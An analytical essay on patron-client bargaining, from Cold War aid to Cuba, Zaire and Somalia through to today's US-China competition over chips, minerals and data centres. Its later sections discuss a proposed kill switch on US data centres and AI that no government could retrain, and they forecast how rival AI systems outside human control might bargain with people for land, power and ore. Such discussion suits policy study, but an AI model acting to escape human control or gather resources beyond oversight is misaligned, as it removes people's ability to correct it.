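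Michael Desch replied in *The Keys that Lock Up the World* (1989) that a poor place could matter if a great power needed its location to defend somewhere richer. The arithmetic of patrols supports this. In 1944 US Navy analysts had a formula for the number of aircraft needed to keep one constantly over a shipping lane. If each aircraft can stay up for ten hours, travels at 150 knots and flies 60 hours a month, the navy needs 15 aircraft at a base 100 miles from the lane. At a base 400 miles away it needs 30, because each one spends most of its flight getting there and back. A small island could therefore save a navy the cost of 15 aircraft and their crews, even if it produced nothing. But this argument works only for particular places and aircraft, and gives little reason to value the many countries without such a location.

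Steven David argued more broadly in *Why the Third World Matters* (1989) that many Third World governments were unstable and could seriously harm American interests, especially the oil supply, however small their economies were.

Much of the spending rested on a different fear, that if one country changed sides, its neighbours would follow. Americans called this the domino theory. Meyer and Wesseler looked for such an effect by testing whether aid to a country's neighbours or trading partners changed how that country voted. The effects were small and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Meyer and Wesseler call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns aid and trade, not revolutions or invasions.

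Lawyers, Guns & Money offers a simpler test by looking at what happened when important clients left. Yugoslavia, Albania, China and Egypt broke with Moscow, and the United States lost Iran, but neither superpower's position collapsed. China is the hardest case for this view, because its quarrel with the Soviet Union led Moscow to keep a large army on the Chinese border for two decades. But China was far larger than any other client, and the loss of Somalia or Sudan had no comparable effect.

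The patrons' spending is hardest to defend where they paid for general alignment. Officials knew what a runway or a listening post was for, and could compare its price with the cost of doing the same job elsewhere. Nobody could say what a slightly friendlier Colombia was worth, so officials in Washington had no way to tell when to stop paying for it.

### Could clients really leave?

Clients could extract more from a patron only if the patron believed they might leave. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern study of power politics, thought they could extort large concessions by threatening to do so. Stephen Walt disagreed in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He thought most American allies preferred the United States for reasons such as ideology and local enemies, not simply because it made the better offer.

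Changing patrons was slow and dangerous. An army that switched arms suppliers had to retrain its pilots and mechanics and replace its ammunition, while its old weapons ran short of parts. Egypt made the switch, but its air force was weak for several years after Moscow cut off supplies, and at one point it turned to China for engines for its Soviet-built fighters. Somalia tried to switch in the middle of a war, which it lost. Haile Selassie depended on American spare parts and never tried to change patrons.

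David's account of why leaders changed sides makes their threats to do so more believable. He argued that Third World rulers often had more to fear from coups and rebellions than from foreign armies, and chose the patron most likely to keep them in power. Jaafar Nimeiri seized power in Sudan in 1969 and brought it close to the Soviet Union. In 1971 Sudanese communists nearly overthrew him, and he turned to the United States, which sent food and later weapons. A ruler in that position would accept years of trouble getting spare parts for his old patron's weapons. But he changed sides in response to danger, and could not easily do so every time he wanted more aid.

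Patrons often gave way even to clients who were unlikely to leave. Lawyers, Guns & Money offers two reasons. The diplomats, officers and intelligence agencies that worked with a client defended the relationship at home because their careers and budgets depended on it. Clients also cared more about most disputes than their patrons did. A land reform or an exchange rate could decide whether a president survived, while for Washington it was one problem among many and rarely worth breaking with the client over.

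A patron's threat to cut off aid carried less force because both governments knew the client might then go to the rival patron. Clients that were too weak to leave could still threaten to collapse. President Valencia of Colombia did not need a Soviet offer when he told the Americans that he could not survive a large devaluation, because he only had to make them think about who might replace him.

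## What clients lost when the rivalry ended

President Valencia's warning that he might fall from power worked in Washington because a government friendlier to Moscow might have replaced him. That danger went away between about 1986 and 1991. Gorbachev needed money at home and better relations with the West, so he began to cut Soviet spending on client states. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In March 1990 the newspaper *Izvestia* printed a list of foreign governments' debts to Moscow, which totalled 85.8 billion roubles, including 15.5 billion owed by Cuba. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991.

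Soviet clients lost their patron because it ran out of money, so their losses are poor evidence of what they had been worth to it. American clients are a better test because the United States was as rich in 1992 as it had been in 1988. It had probably been paying the clients it then dropped in order to deny them to the Soviet Union, and it had some other use for those it kept paying.

### How much aid fell

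American foreign aid fell by half in real terms after the Cold War, according to Collins in *The Global Strategic Effects of South-South Foreign Aid*. Individual clients did much better or worse than that. The table gives approximate figures, not adjusted for inflation.

| Client | Patron | Aid per year before | Early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Soviet Union | $4.3 billion | Almost none from 1992 |
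| Afghanistan | Soviet Union | $3 billion | None from 1992 |
| Pakistan | United States | $600 million | Almost no new aid after October 1990 |
| Somalia | United States | $100 million | Emergency relief only |
| Egypt | United States | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

Afghanistan's communist government survived for three years after the Soviet army withdrew. It fell in April 1992, less than four months after Soviet money and weapons stopped.

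Boschini and Olofsgård (2001), in *Foreign Aid*, tested whether Western donors cut aid because the Eastern bloc had weakened or for other reasons, such as budget deficits or the new demand for help in Eastern Europe. They compared the aid given by 17 donors from 1970 to 1997 with the military spending of the Warsaw Pact (after 1990, of Russia alone), allowing for each donor's income, population and previous year's aid. In the 1970s and 1980s, donors gave more when the Eastern bloc was spending more on its forces, but in the 1990s this relationship disappeared. In theory, a weaker enemy could have led to more aid by letting donors spend less on their own armies. Deficits, unemployment and aid to Eastern Europe added little to the explanation. Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden were exceptions, and seem never to have given aid for security reasons.

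This evidence is weaker than it looks. All 17 donors faced the same Soviet army, so the study has only one figure for the threat in each of 28 years, and anything else that changed around 1990 could have produced the same break. It is also unclear which recipients lost most. The early version of the study found that countries receiving American military aid got less development aid in the 1990s, though not from every donor. But the published version, *Foreign aid* (Boschini and Olofsgård 2007), reports no robust effect on who got the money.

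### Cuba

Cuba lost ordinary trade with the Soviet bloc as well as its subsidy. Its imports fell from about $8 billion in 1989 to about $2 billion in 1993, a bigger drop than the loss of aid can explain, since even the higher estimates of Soviet aid are only about $4.5 billion a year. The bloc had accounted for about four-fifths of Cuba's trade. Cuban factories and sugar mills ran on Soviet oil and spare parts, and Cuba had no money to buy replacements elsewhere. The sugar harvest fell from about 8 million tons in 1990 to about 4 million in 1993, which left less to export. Official figures show output falling by about 35% in four years. Food became so short that about 50,000 people suffered nerve damage linked to poor diet.

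Castro was responsible for some of Cuba's losses. In 1986 he closed the private farmers' markets and stopped paying Cuba's Western creditors, so Cuba could not borrow from them when the Soviet money ended. Vietnam lost at least $1 billion a year in Soviet aid and was also under an American embargo, yet its economy grew by about 6% in 1991 and faster the next year. Its government had begun to free prices and farming in 1986. But Vietnam also had new offshore oil to sell and had depended less on Moscow, so policy does not explain the whole difference.

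Castro could not switch patrons as Sadat had, because the United States had spent thirty years trying to get rid of him. It tightened its embargo in 1992. The rivalry had raised what Moscow would pay for Cuba but had never given Cuba another possible patron. Russia paid rent for the listening post at Lourdes until 2001, and around 2000 Venezuela, under Hugo Chávez, began to supply cheap oil. Castro stayed in power throughout, unlike Mobutu and Barre.

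### Mobutu's Zaire

In June 1989 Mobutu became the first African head of state to visit President George H. W. Bush. By then Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola under an agreement signed the previous December, and the United States would soon have less use for the Zairean airfield it used to supply Angolan rebels. In late 1990 Congress ended direct aid to Mobutu's government because of corruption and human rights abuses, which American officials had known about for years. By 1993 the United States was refusing him a visa.

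Zaire's economy was collapsing for domestic reasons. Copper output fell from more than 400,000 tons a year in the late 1980s to less than 50,000 in 1994, after Mobutu and his circle had spent years taking the mining company's earnings instead of repairing its mines. Unpaid soldiers looted the capital, Kinshasa, in September 1991. The government printed money to pay its bills, and prices rose by thousands of percent a year. American aid had been too small to prevent any of this.

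The loss of American protection mattered more when Zaire was invaded. In 1978 the United States had helped to repel rebels from Marxist Angola. In October 1996 Rwanda and Uganda, both on good terms with Washington, backed a rebellion in the east, partly to break up refugee camps from which the perpetrators of the 1994 Rwandan genocide were launching attacks. France called for an international force, but no Western government sent troops to save Mobutu, and he hired a few hundred mercenaries instead. Kinshasa fell in May 1997, and Mobutu, who had cancer, died in exile that September.

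He had survived for more than six years after Congress ended the aid, so losing it did not bring him down by itself. Corruption had left him with an army that would not fight, and because the rivalry had ended, nobody else would defend him.

### Somalia

Siad Barre lost American support before the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1988 he and Ethiopia's Mengistu agreed to stop helping each other's rebels. Somali rebels who had to leave Ethiopia attacked the cities of northern Somalia, and Barre's forces bombed Hargeisa, the largest of them, and killed tens of thousands of people. Members of Congress held up military aid, and by 1990 most economic aid had stopped too. In the mid-1980s donors had paid for the government's entire development budget and about half of its running costs.

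The massacre is enough to explain the American decision, but Washington had tolerated Barre's earlier abuses while it worried about the Soviet position in Ethiopia. By 1988 Moscow was trying to spend less in Ethiopia, so Barre could not threaten to return to the Soviet side. The port of Berbera was also of little value to Washington. When the United States needed bases for the war against Iraq in 1990, Saudi Arabia opened its own.

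Barre fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991, and rival militias fought over what was left of the state. The north declared independence that May. The causes of the war were mostly Somali, including the defeat in the Ogaden and Barre's reliance on a few favoured clans, though two successive patrons had supplied the weapons. In Ethiopia, losing a patron ruined the ruler without destroying the state. Mengistu lost his Soviet arms and fell four months after Barre, but the rebels who replaced him formed a working government.

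American troops went to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine. President Clinton pulled them out by March 1994, after 18 of them died in one battle.

### Who kept their price

In *America in the Third World* (1994), a US Army War College study, Metz urged withdrawal from much of the Third World. From a realist perspective, the exceptions were countries on an important route, countries with a valuable resource, and countries that could upset the balance between great powers, perhaps with nuclear weapons. This describes the next decade fairly well. But Metz also expected the chance of a major American land war in the Third World to fall almost to zero within ten years, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

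Egypt kept its American aid because the money supported its peace with Israel, which Washington wanted with or without a Soviet rival. After Egypt joined the coalition against Iraq in 1990, the United States cancelled about $7 billion of its military debt. Egypt's bargaining power did not grow after that. The annual military grant has stayed at $1.3 billion since 1987 and has lost more than half its value to inflation, and Washington began to reduce the economic aid in the late 1990s.

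Oil producers received protection instead of money. The United States sent about 500,000 troops to defend Saudi Arabia and drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the Gulf monarchies paid more than half the cost. Oil did not help Iraq. Meyer and Wesseler estimate that Moscow valued Iraq more than any other country in the late 1970s, but in November 1990 the Soviet Union voted to authorize force against it.

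Countries that hosted bases did well only if the United States still had a use for them. The Philippines lost its payments, but Collins reports that American aid to Djibouti rose tenfold after the attacks of September 2001, when Washington wanted a base there for a counterterrorism unit. Central and South Asia's share of the American aid budget rose from 2% to 26% in the ten years after the attacks, partly because of the war in Afghanistan.

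Pakistan lost its American aid as the Cold War ended and regained it about a decade later. American law allowed the aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year while Pakistan was passing American arms to Afghan rebels. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify it and the aid stopped. American intelligence may also have had stronger evidence of a bomb by then. After September 2001 Washington needed Pakistan's roads and airspace again, and the aid soon returned to more than $1 billion a year, although Pakistan had by then tested nuclear weapons.

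### Conditions that began to work

Collins argues that American aid became more effective as it shrank, because recipients had lost their best source of leverage, the option of turning to a rival donor. When Washington threatened Ethiopia's aid over human rights in 1977, Moscow replaced it with a package four times as large. In November 1991, by contrast, Western donors suspended new aid to Kenya, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalize opposition parties. After donors froze most aid to Malawi in 1992, President Hastings Banda held and lost a referendum on one-party rule in 1993, then lost the presidency in 1994.

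Statistical studies find the same change. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalyzed data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War. He argues that while donors feared losing a client to Moscow, their threats to cut off its ruler were not credible. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, finds that aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War. It also finds that dictators who were strategically important to donors could still use aid to hold on to power afterwards.

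When aid conditions changed around 1990, one-party rule had also just collapsed in Eastern Europe, and many African governments were bankrupt and facing protests. Still, a general wave of democracy does not easily explain the exception for strategically important dictators. The main beneficiaries were opposition politicians and voters in countries that donors could offend without much risk to their own interests, and some of them gained less than they had hoped. Moi won the elections of 1992 and 1997 against a divided opposition and stayed in office until 2002.

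This leverage weakened when China became a large donor. After a military coup in Thailand in 2006, the United States withdrew $29 million in aid and China offered $49 million. Cambodia was negotiating $600 million in loans from Western donors, who wanted reforms, when China offered about the same amount without requiring reforms. But Collins thinks Chinese competition was weaker than Soviet competition had been, partly because most of the money came as loans and business deals.

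### China after USAID

The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, so recipients again faced the departure of a major donor. Meyer and Wesseler's model predicts that China will respond by cutting its own aid to most countries, because it no longer has to compete with the United States there. The projection starts from aid and UN votes in 2015–19 and reduces American aid to five cents a person, the least any developing country received then. Chinese aid also buys more influence without American competition, which gives China a reason to spend more. But in most countries the incentive to cut is stronger, and the model predicts that Chinese aid will fall by as much as 20% in some of them.

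American aid fell steeply. DeSilver (2026), in *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration*, puts it at $47.3 billion in fiscal 2025, over $24 billion less than the year before. OECD figures in *西方最大的“出钱人”撤了，全球为何突然面临一次惊险抉择* (2026), an essay in the Chinese journal 文化纵横, show total aid from the main donor countries falling by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record. But the United States still gives some aid. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, note that the government ended about 83% of USAID's awards and then resumed spending without the agency. Meyer and Wesseler also modelled a partial shutdown, in which Chinese aid still fell in most countries.

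So far China has neither filled the gap left by U.S. aid cuts nor clearly cut its own aid. Sun, in *Trump 2.0*, reports that the budget of China's commerce ministry, which manages most bilateral aid, rose by 4.4% in 2026 to 23.4 billion yuan, about $3.4 billion. China's donations to international organizations fell slightly. Rothschild (2026), in *China Views U.S. Foreign Aid Retrenchment as a ‘Historic Opportunity’*, finds that China took over a few high-profile projects but did not increase its commitments. China's aid agency, CIDCA, promises more money in *China prioritizes development, maintains consistent foreign aid policies* (2026).

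The projection is right, then, that China would not step in, but the cut it predicted has not appeared in the totals. Data on individual countries would be a fairer test, since the model has Chinese aid falling in Burundi and rising in Liberia. Sun notes that China has not published complete aid data since 2018, so outsiders cannot easily check. China may also be holding back for reasons unrelated to American competition, such as its slowing economy. According to Devex's *Is China headed toward becoming the next aid superpower*, China's aid-like funding peaked at $12.1 billion in 2018 and then fell by almost 39%, years before USAID closed.

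Sun's account of Chinese thinking fits the model better. Beijing believes that America's allies and partners have a weaker negotiating position now that Washington supports them less firmly, and it is less willing to accommodate them. Southeast Asian governments are having to accept less money on harder terms, according to the Lowy Institute's *US aid cuts are hitting Southeast Asia especially hard*. International development banks are filling some of the gap, mostly with loans that the poorest countries may struggle to repay.

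## What AI powers want from other countries today

Aid budgets have been shrinking, but the United States and China have new reasons to bargain with other countries because neither can build AI alone. In 2025 and 2026, both looked abroad for chipmaking machines, chips, minerals, electricity, land, money, customers, and support for their technical and legal rules. Here, an "AI bloc" means one of these two powers and its partners.

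Chips are the hardest of these to replace. Factories print a chip's circuits onto silicon with light, and Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, which makes the chips that Nvidia designs, still has close to 90% of its capacity in Taiwan, according to ORF Middle East. The chips go into data centres, where computers train AI models and run them for customers. The largest planned sites would each use several gigawatts, and a big nuclear reactor produces about one.

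Each power also wants to keep these things from the other. The United States requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates, according to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that American computing capacity abroad could "crowd out" China. Some foreign data centres are therefore valuable for keeping a rival out as well as for commercial reasons.

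### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a ten-square-mile, five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for American cloud companies to serve them without much delay, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand.

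Besides offering land and power, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and would match the value of the chips it received dollar for dollar, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). In return, Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the Emirati AI company building the campus, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. The UAE also promised strict checks on who used the computers.

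So the UAE was paying for permission to buy chips, much as the Shah of Iran had paid for permission to buy American weapons. The chips came slowly. The first licences, in October 2025, included none for G42, and later licences depended partly on how the Emirati investments went. In November the US government authorized up to 35,000 chips for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The first batch had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

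In July 2026, after the UAE had helped it in the war against Iran, the United States began letting Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), cites the country's "key role" in the war, its investments in the United States and its controls on re-exports. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* calls the new access a reward. But the permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply again unless they have become American companies by then.

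The UAE had already used its Chinese connections as leverage. Under President Biden, G42 agreed to cut its ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would break with China completely. Their doubt may have delayed the UAE's access to chips, but it may also have preserved some Emirati leverage, since Washington has less reason to keep rewarding a client that it thinks can no longer turn back to China.

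Like the American spy planes at Peshawar, the campus has made its host a target. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening the Abu Dhabi site, which is near an air base with American troops. The UAE is now likely to spread later phases of the campus across the country and is considering putting some buildings underground or inside mountains.

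### Congo's copper and cobalt

Congo wanted protection more than technology when it signed its partnership with Washington on 4 December 2025. Under the agreement, summarized in IEA's *DRC-US Strategic Partnership Agreement*, Congo lists mines and exploration areas in a "Strategic Asset Reserve", and American investors get the right to make the first offer on them. In return, Congo got American diplomatic support against the armed groups in its east, according to New Vision's *US targets Africa's critical minerals to counter rivals* (2026).

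Congo has so far done more of its part than the United States has. It changed its tax law in August 2026, before the deadline, according to allAfrica's *Un an après l'accord stratégique avec les États-Unis* (2026). It also delivered its first 12,000 tonnes of copper to the American stockpile of critical minerals, though this was a trial shipment and Congo mines more than three million tonnes a year. The Biden administration had already announced the main American loan, $553 million for work in Angola on a port and railway that will carry Congolese minerals. Fighting continues in eastern Congo. In November 2026 the Congolese government urged Washington to "move from signed agreements to actual investments".

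In October, MiningMX's *US-backed group nears completion of Glencore Congo mine deal* (2026) reported that a consortium backed by the US government was close to buying stakes in two copper and cobalt mines in Congo that belong to the trading company Glencore. Glencore already runs these mines, so the purchase would change who gets the metal more than how much Congo produces.

Congo did not have to cut ties with China to work with the United States. Its foreign minister said in July that the country needs several partners, according to News Radio KOTA's *Resource rich nation praises US ties amid Washington-Beijing critical minerals race* (2026). Chinese companies have invested in African mines since the 1990s. Congo's state mining company has promised American buyers 100,000 tonnes of copper from Tenke Fungurume, a mine that a Chinese company controls.

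African governments have also used export bans. Congo announced another suspension of cobalt exports from December 2026 to support the price. Zimbabwe stopped exporting raw minerals in February and will ban such exports completely in 2027. Mining companies hurried to build lithium processing plants there, and a Chinese company finished the first. Zimbabwe's demand for local processing is easier to sustain than a high price, because a factory is expensive to move.

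The agreement may draw Washington into Congolese politics, as support for Mobutu once did. President Tshisekedi's coalition wants to change the constitution to allow him a third term. Neema (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that Tshisekedi is implicating Washington in this effort and that American silence could prove damaging. American politics could also hinder the agreement, since Democrats won control of Congress in November and plan to investigate how the Trump administration negotiated its minerals deals.

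### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership meant to keep the supply of chips, minerals and other AI inputs out of China's control. It had more than 20 members after Germany, Argentina and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The United States offered members $50 million in aid, a system to speed up trade in AI-related goods, and a training programme with Stanford University. It asked for political support as well as secure supplies. At the June summit, 35 countries backed a declaration in favour of "pro-growth" AI policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). Such backing is the modern equivalent of a friendly UN vote, and its value is about as hard to measure.

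In November ten countries, including the United States and India, signed a further declaration in San Francisco that treats protecting critical supply chains as a shared task. It creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Washington has proposed a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the source of the money is unclear. Neither the United States nor India has given up much, so India has kept most of its freedom of action. It has been building its own computing capacity since 2024, starting with roughly 34,000 AI chips.

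The Netherlands probably provides the most valuable service of any member, because it has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. It could in theory ask for something in return, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Washington can therefore block some sales to China without Dutch consent. It still depends on the Netherlands for new machines and for the spare parts and engineers that keep the old ones running, whereas Haile Selassie, as a client, depended on his American patron for spare parts.

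### Competing for customers

AI companies need customers to pay for their data centres, and their governments expect the sales to bring influence. *Why the Artificial Intelligence Cold War Matters for Digital Development Practitioners* (Vota, 2025) reports that Huawei and Alibaba offer poorer governments complete AI systems, often as part of Chinese infrastructure projects, while American companies sell cloud services and stress privacy. China and the United States also train foreign officials. Vota hopes that poorer countries can get better terms by taking something from each, as some non-aligned states did, but also sees growing pressure on them to choose a side.

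A customer that has built its offices and services around one supplier is easy to threaten. According to Brookings, in June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most advanced models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. American customers lost access too, which would discourage the government from repeating such an order, but better identity checks would remove that protection. Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download, and a government that keeps copies can go on using them after a quarrel, though they are usually some months behind the best American models.

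### Forethought's plan for middle powers

In 2026 Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed a plan for middle powers, countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan that matter to AI but do not lead it. It thinks American companies are the most likely to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that the United States might then produce as much as 99% of the world's output. Until then, Washington needs the middle powers' help to stay ahead of China. Forethought wants them to use this period to secure lasting access to the most advanced models on the same commercial terms as American companies.

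Access to AI models might be enough for other countries to benefit from them. A model earns money only when combined with factories, workers, brands and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain would go to the owners of these resources. The argument is weakest on labour, since robots and better models could replace many of these workers and experts.

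Forethought suggests several ways for middle powers to secure access to American AI. They could host data centres for American companies, which would also give the companies some protection from their own government. Middle powers could also buy large stakes in the companies, use their models so widely that cutting these countries off would be expensive, and support American foreign policy. Forethought also recommends that they build a relationship with China, so that sending it their chips and chipmaking machines would be a credible option if Washington refused them access.

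Taiwan shows the difficulty with this last idea. It has the most valuable asset of any middle power but cannot threaten to side with a government that wants to annex it. Japan and South Korea depend on American forces for their defence. The Netherlands could make the threat more easily, but American export rules would make it harder to carry out. Forethought accepts that governments are nowhere near considering such a move but thinks this may change as they see what AI can do.

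The plan's most unusual element is a kill switch, a way for allies to destroy American data centres if Washington stops sharing its AI. It addresses a real problem. Portugal let American aircraft land in 1973 but sought its reward later, when Washington was no longer in a hurry. Chip suppliers would have the same problem if the United States became so powerful that it no longer needed them. The switch would let them punish a broken promise even after they had nothing left to offer.

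Washington would have to accept the switch while it still badly needed foreign chips, and then leave it in place. A government with superintelligence could probably find a way to disable the switch or protect its data centres. The switch would also be dangerous in the meantime, because an ally could use it by mistake or a hostile state could seize it. Forethought thinks the switch is realistic only at a late stage, when governments understand what is at risk, but it also says the allies would have less to bargain with by then.

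As a fallback, middle powers would ask the United States to build superintelligence that refuses to help it attack or subjugate other countries. The United States could still use the system to grow rich and defend itself. But a later government might retrain or replace the system, so the restriction would be binding only if nobody could do either. Forethought concedes that ensuring this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might reasonably find insane.

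Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wants middle powers to rely less on threats. In a summary of an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he recommends that they build data centres quickly and offer them to American companies in exchange for access. He expects the lag behind the best models, now about four months, to grow. He thinks European countries could eventually become unable to resist American demands for land, resources or bases. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in putting advanced AI to use. This would make them richer but would not obviously stop a supplier from cutting them off.

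### How long each input will stay scarce

AI powers need all of these inputs to some degree, so a country's leverage depends mostly on the answers to the other three questions about any asset. The table applies these questions to each input, and the periods in its last column are rough guesses.

| Input | Alternatives | Taking it without consent | Rival demand | Likely to stay scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
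| Most advanced chipmaking machines | None yet | Impractical, though Washington can block some sales to China | Very strong | Ten years or so |
| Advanced chips | Few outside Taiwan | An invasion would probably wreck the factories | Very strong | Five to ten years |
| Electricity and land | Many countries | Rarely worth it | Moderate | A few years |
| Minerals | Several countries, at a higher price | Companies can buy mines, but the state can stop exports | Strong | One to three years, longer where one country does the refining |
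| Capital | Many investors | Impractical | Moderate | While AI companies spend more than they earn |
| Customers | Many, mostly small | Impractical | Strong | While AI companies need more sales |
| Support for rules | Many governments | Impractical, though trade threats help | Strong | While the powers care what others think |

Advanced AI could shorten all these periods by helping engineers design new machines, find substitutes for minerals or build power stations faster. It could also lengthen some of them for a while, because a sudden rise in demand for data centres would make chips and power scarcer until new factories opened.

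The Gulf states are in a weaker position than the size of their projects suggests. Many countries can offer electricity and land, and the UAE's most unusual contribution is money. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing a financing round of $20–30 billion with investors in the region in November 2026. Saudi Arabia and the UAE still need American chips and American companies to run the data centres they pay for. If the Americans withdraw, the Gulf governments will be left with expensive buildings and ageing equipment.

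### Where the Cold War comparison fails

During the Cold War, governments controlled almost everything patrons offered, including the weapons. Now private companies own the models, design the chips and make their own arrangements with foreign governments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became a familiar figure in the Gulf. When he fell from power in November 2026, investors and officials wondered what would happen to the Gulf's chip orders. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock (2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*) that the deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to keep its contracts but announce fewer new ones.

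A client government that Washington refuses can ask a company such as Nvidia to lobby for it, since Nvidia earns more when it sells more chips. This resembles the Shah's use of the CIA, except that Nvidia has shareholders to satisfy and much more money at stake. Private interests can also make a deal look suspect. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the July rule favoured MGX, an Emirati state investment firm that had used a cryptocurrency linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and demanded that the commerce secretary testify.

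The United States and China also trade with each other far more than the Cold War powers did. American goods trade with China was roughly $580 billion in 2024, while trade with the Soviet Union seldom exceeded about $5 billion a year. Each power therefore has direct leverage over the other, as China showed with rare earths, and less need to work through clients. They can also make deals without consulting their clients. In 2025 the United States began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, designed for China, and later reversed the decision. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy again for some more powerful chips. The UAE gave up its AI ties with China to get American chips, and China can now apply to buy some of them without giving up anything comparable.

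## Land, materials and labour as things people could offer rival AI systems

The United States and China cannot yet build AI without Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips and Congolese copper, and they usually buy these because that is cheaper than seizing them. A bloc of rival AI systems outside human control would need many of the same inputs at first. No such bloc exists yet, so claims about what it would need or pay are forecasts.

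### How long such systems would need people

As of late 2026, AI systems can often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots lag well behind. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee agree that companies are making thousands of humanoid robots, but that these are not yet very useful. Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, mainly blames the software that controls them. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, also blames the hardware. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes a sense of touch that they mostly lack, and their parts wear out quickly.

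In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. It would have to run power stations, mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers and then chips from it, and put up buildings to hold the chips. In January 2026 Cotra thought this might happen within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

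Both forecasts are personal judgements. Lee's is based partly on watching small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus but were still not everywhere six years later. Cotra expects AI companies to automate their own suppliers faster than that, because a shortage of chips already holds them back.

People would start to lose leverage long before AI became self-sufficient. Lee and Cotra can both imagine an economy in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

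### Sites and power

An AI system runs on chips in a building with a large supply of electricity. At first it would depend on people to repair the cooling, replace failed parts and operate the power station. The owner of a suitable site could ask for something in return for its use, but probably not much, because many countries have land and electricity, and computing can usually be done far from its users. A rival system's bid would help the owner only if good sites had become scarce.

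If robots could build and maintain power stations, AI systems would no longer need the stations' human operators. The systems would still need land and energy, probably more of both as they grew, so landowners would have something to sell for longer than anyone else, provided that the systems needed their consent.

The closest Cold War case is Diego Garcia, where the Americans did not need the islanders' labour. A landowner would be in much the same position as the islanders if AI systems could run the site with robots.

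### Minerals and factories

AI systems could buy minerals from people without needing their labour. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that such a sale can benefit both sides whenever an AI system can make better use of a resource than its owner can. But this reason to trade lasts only until the resource has changed hands, so an owner who sells ore over many years can keep bargaining for longer than one who sells the mine.

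Existing stocks are also easy to take, as American and British troops showed when they removed captured uranium ore from Stassfurt. Ore still in the ground has to be dug out, so miners would keep some leverage until machines could replace them. Even before then, a system might find a substitute for the ore, as American factories did for natural rubber when they learned to make synthetic rubber.

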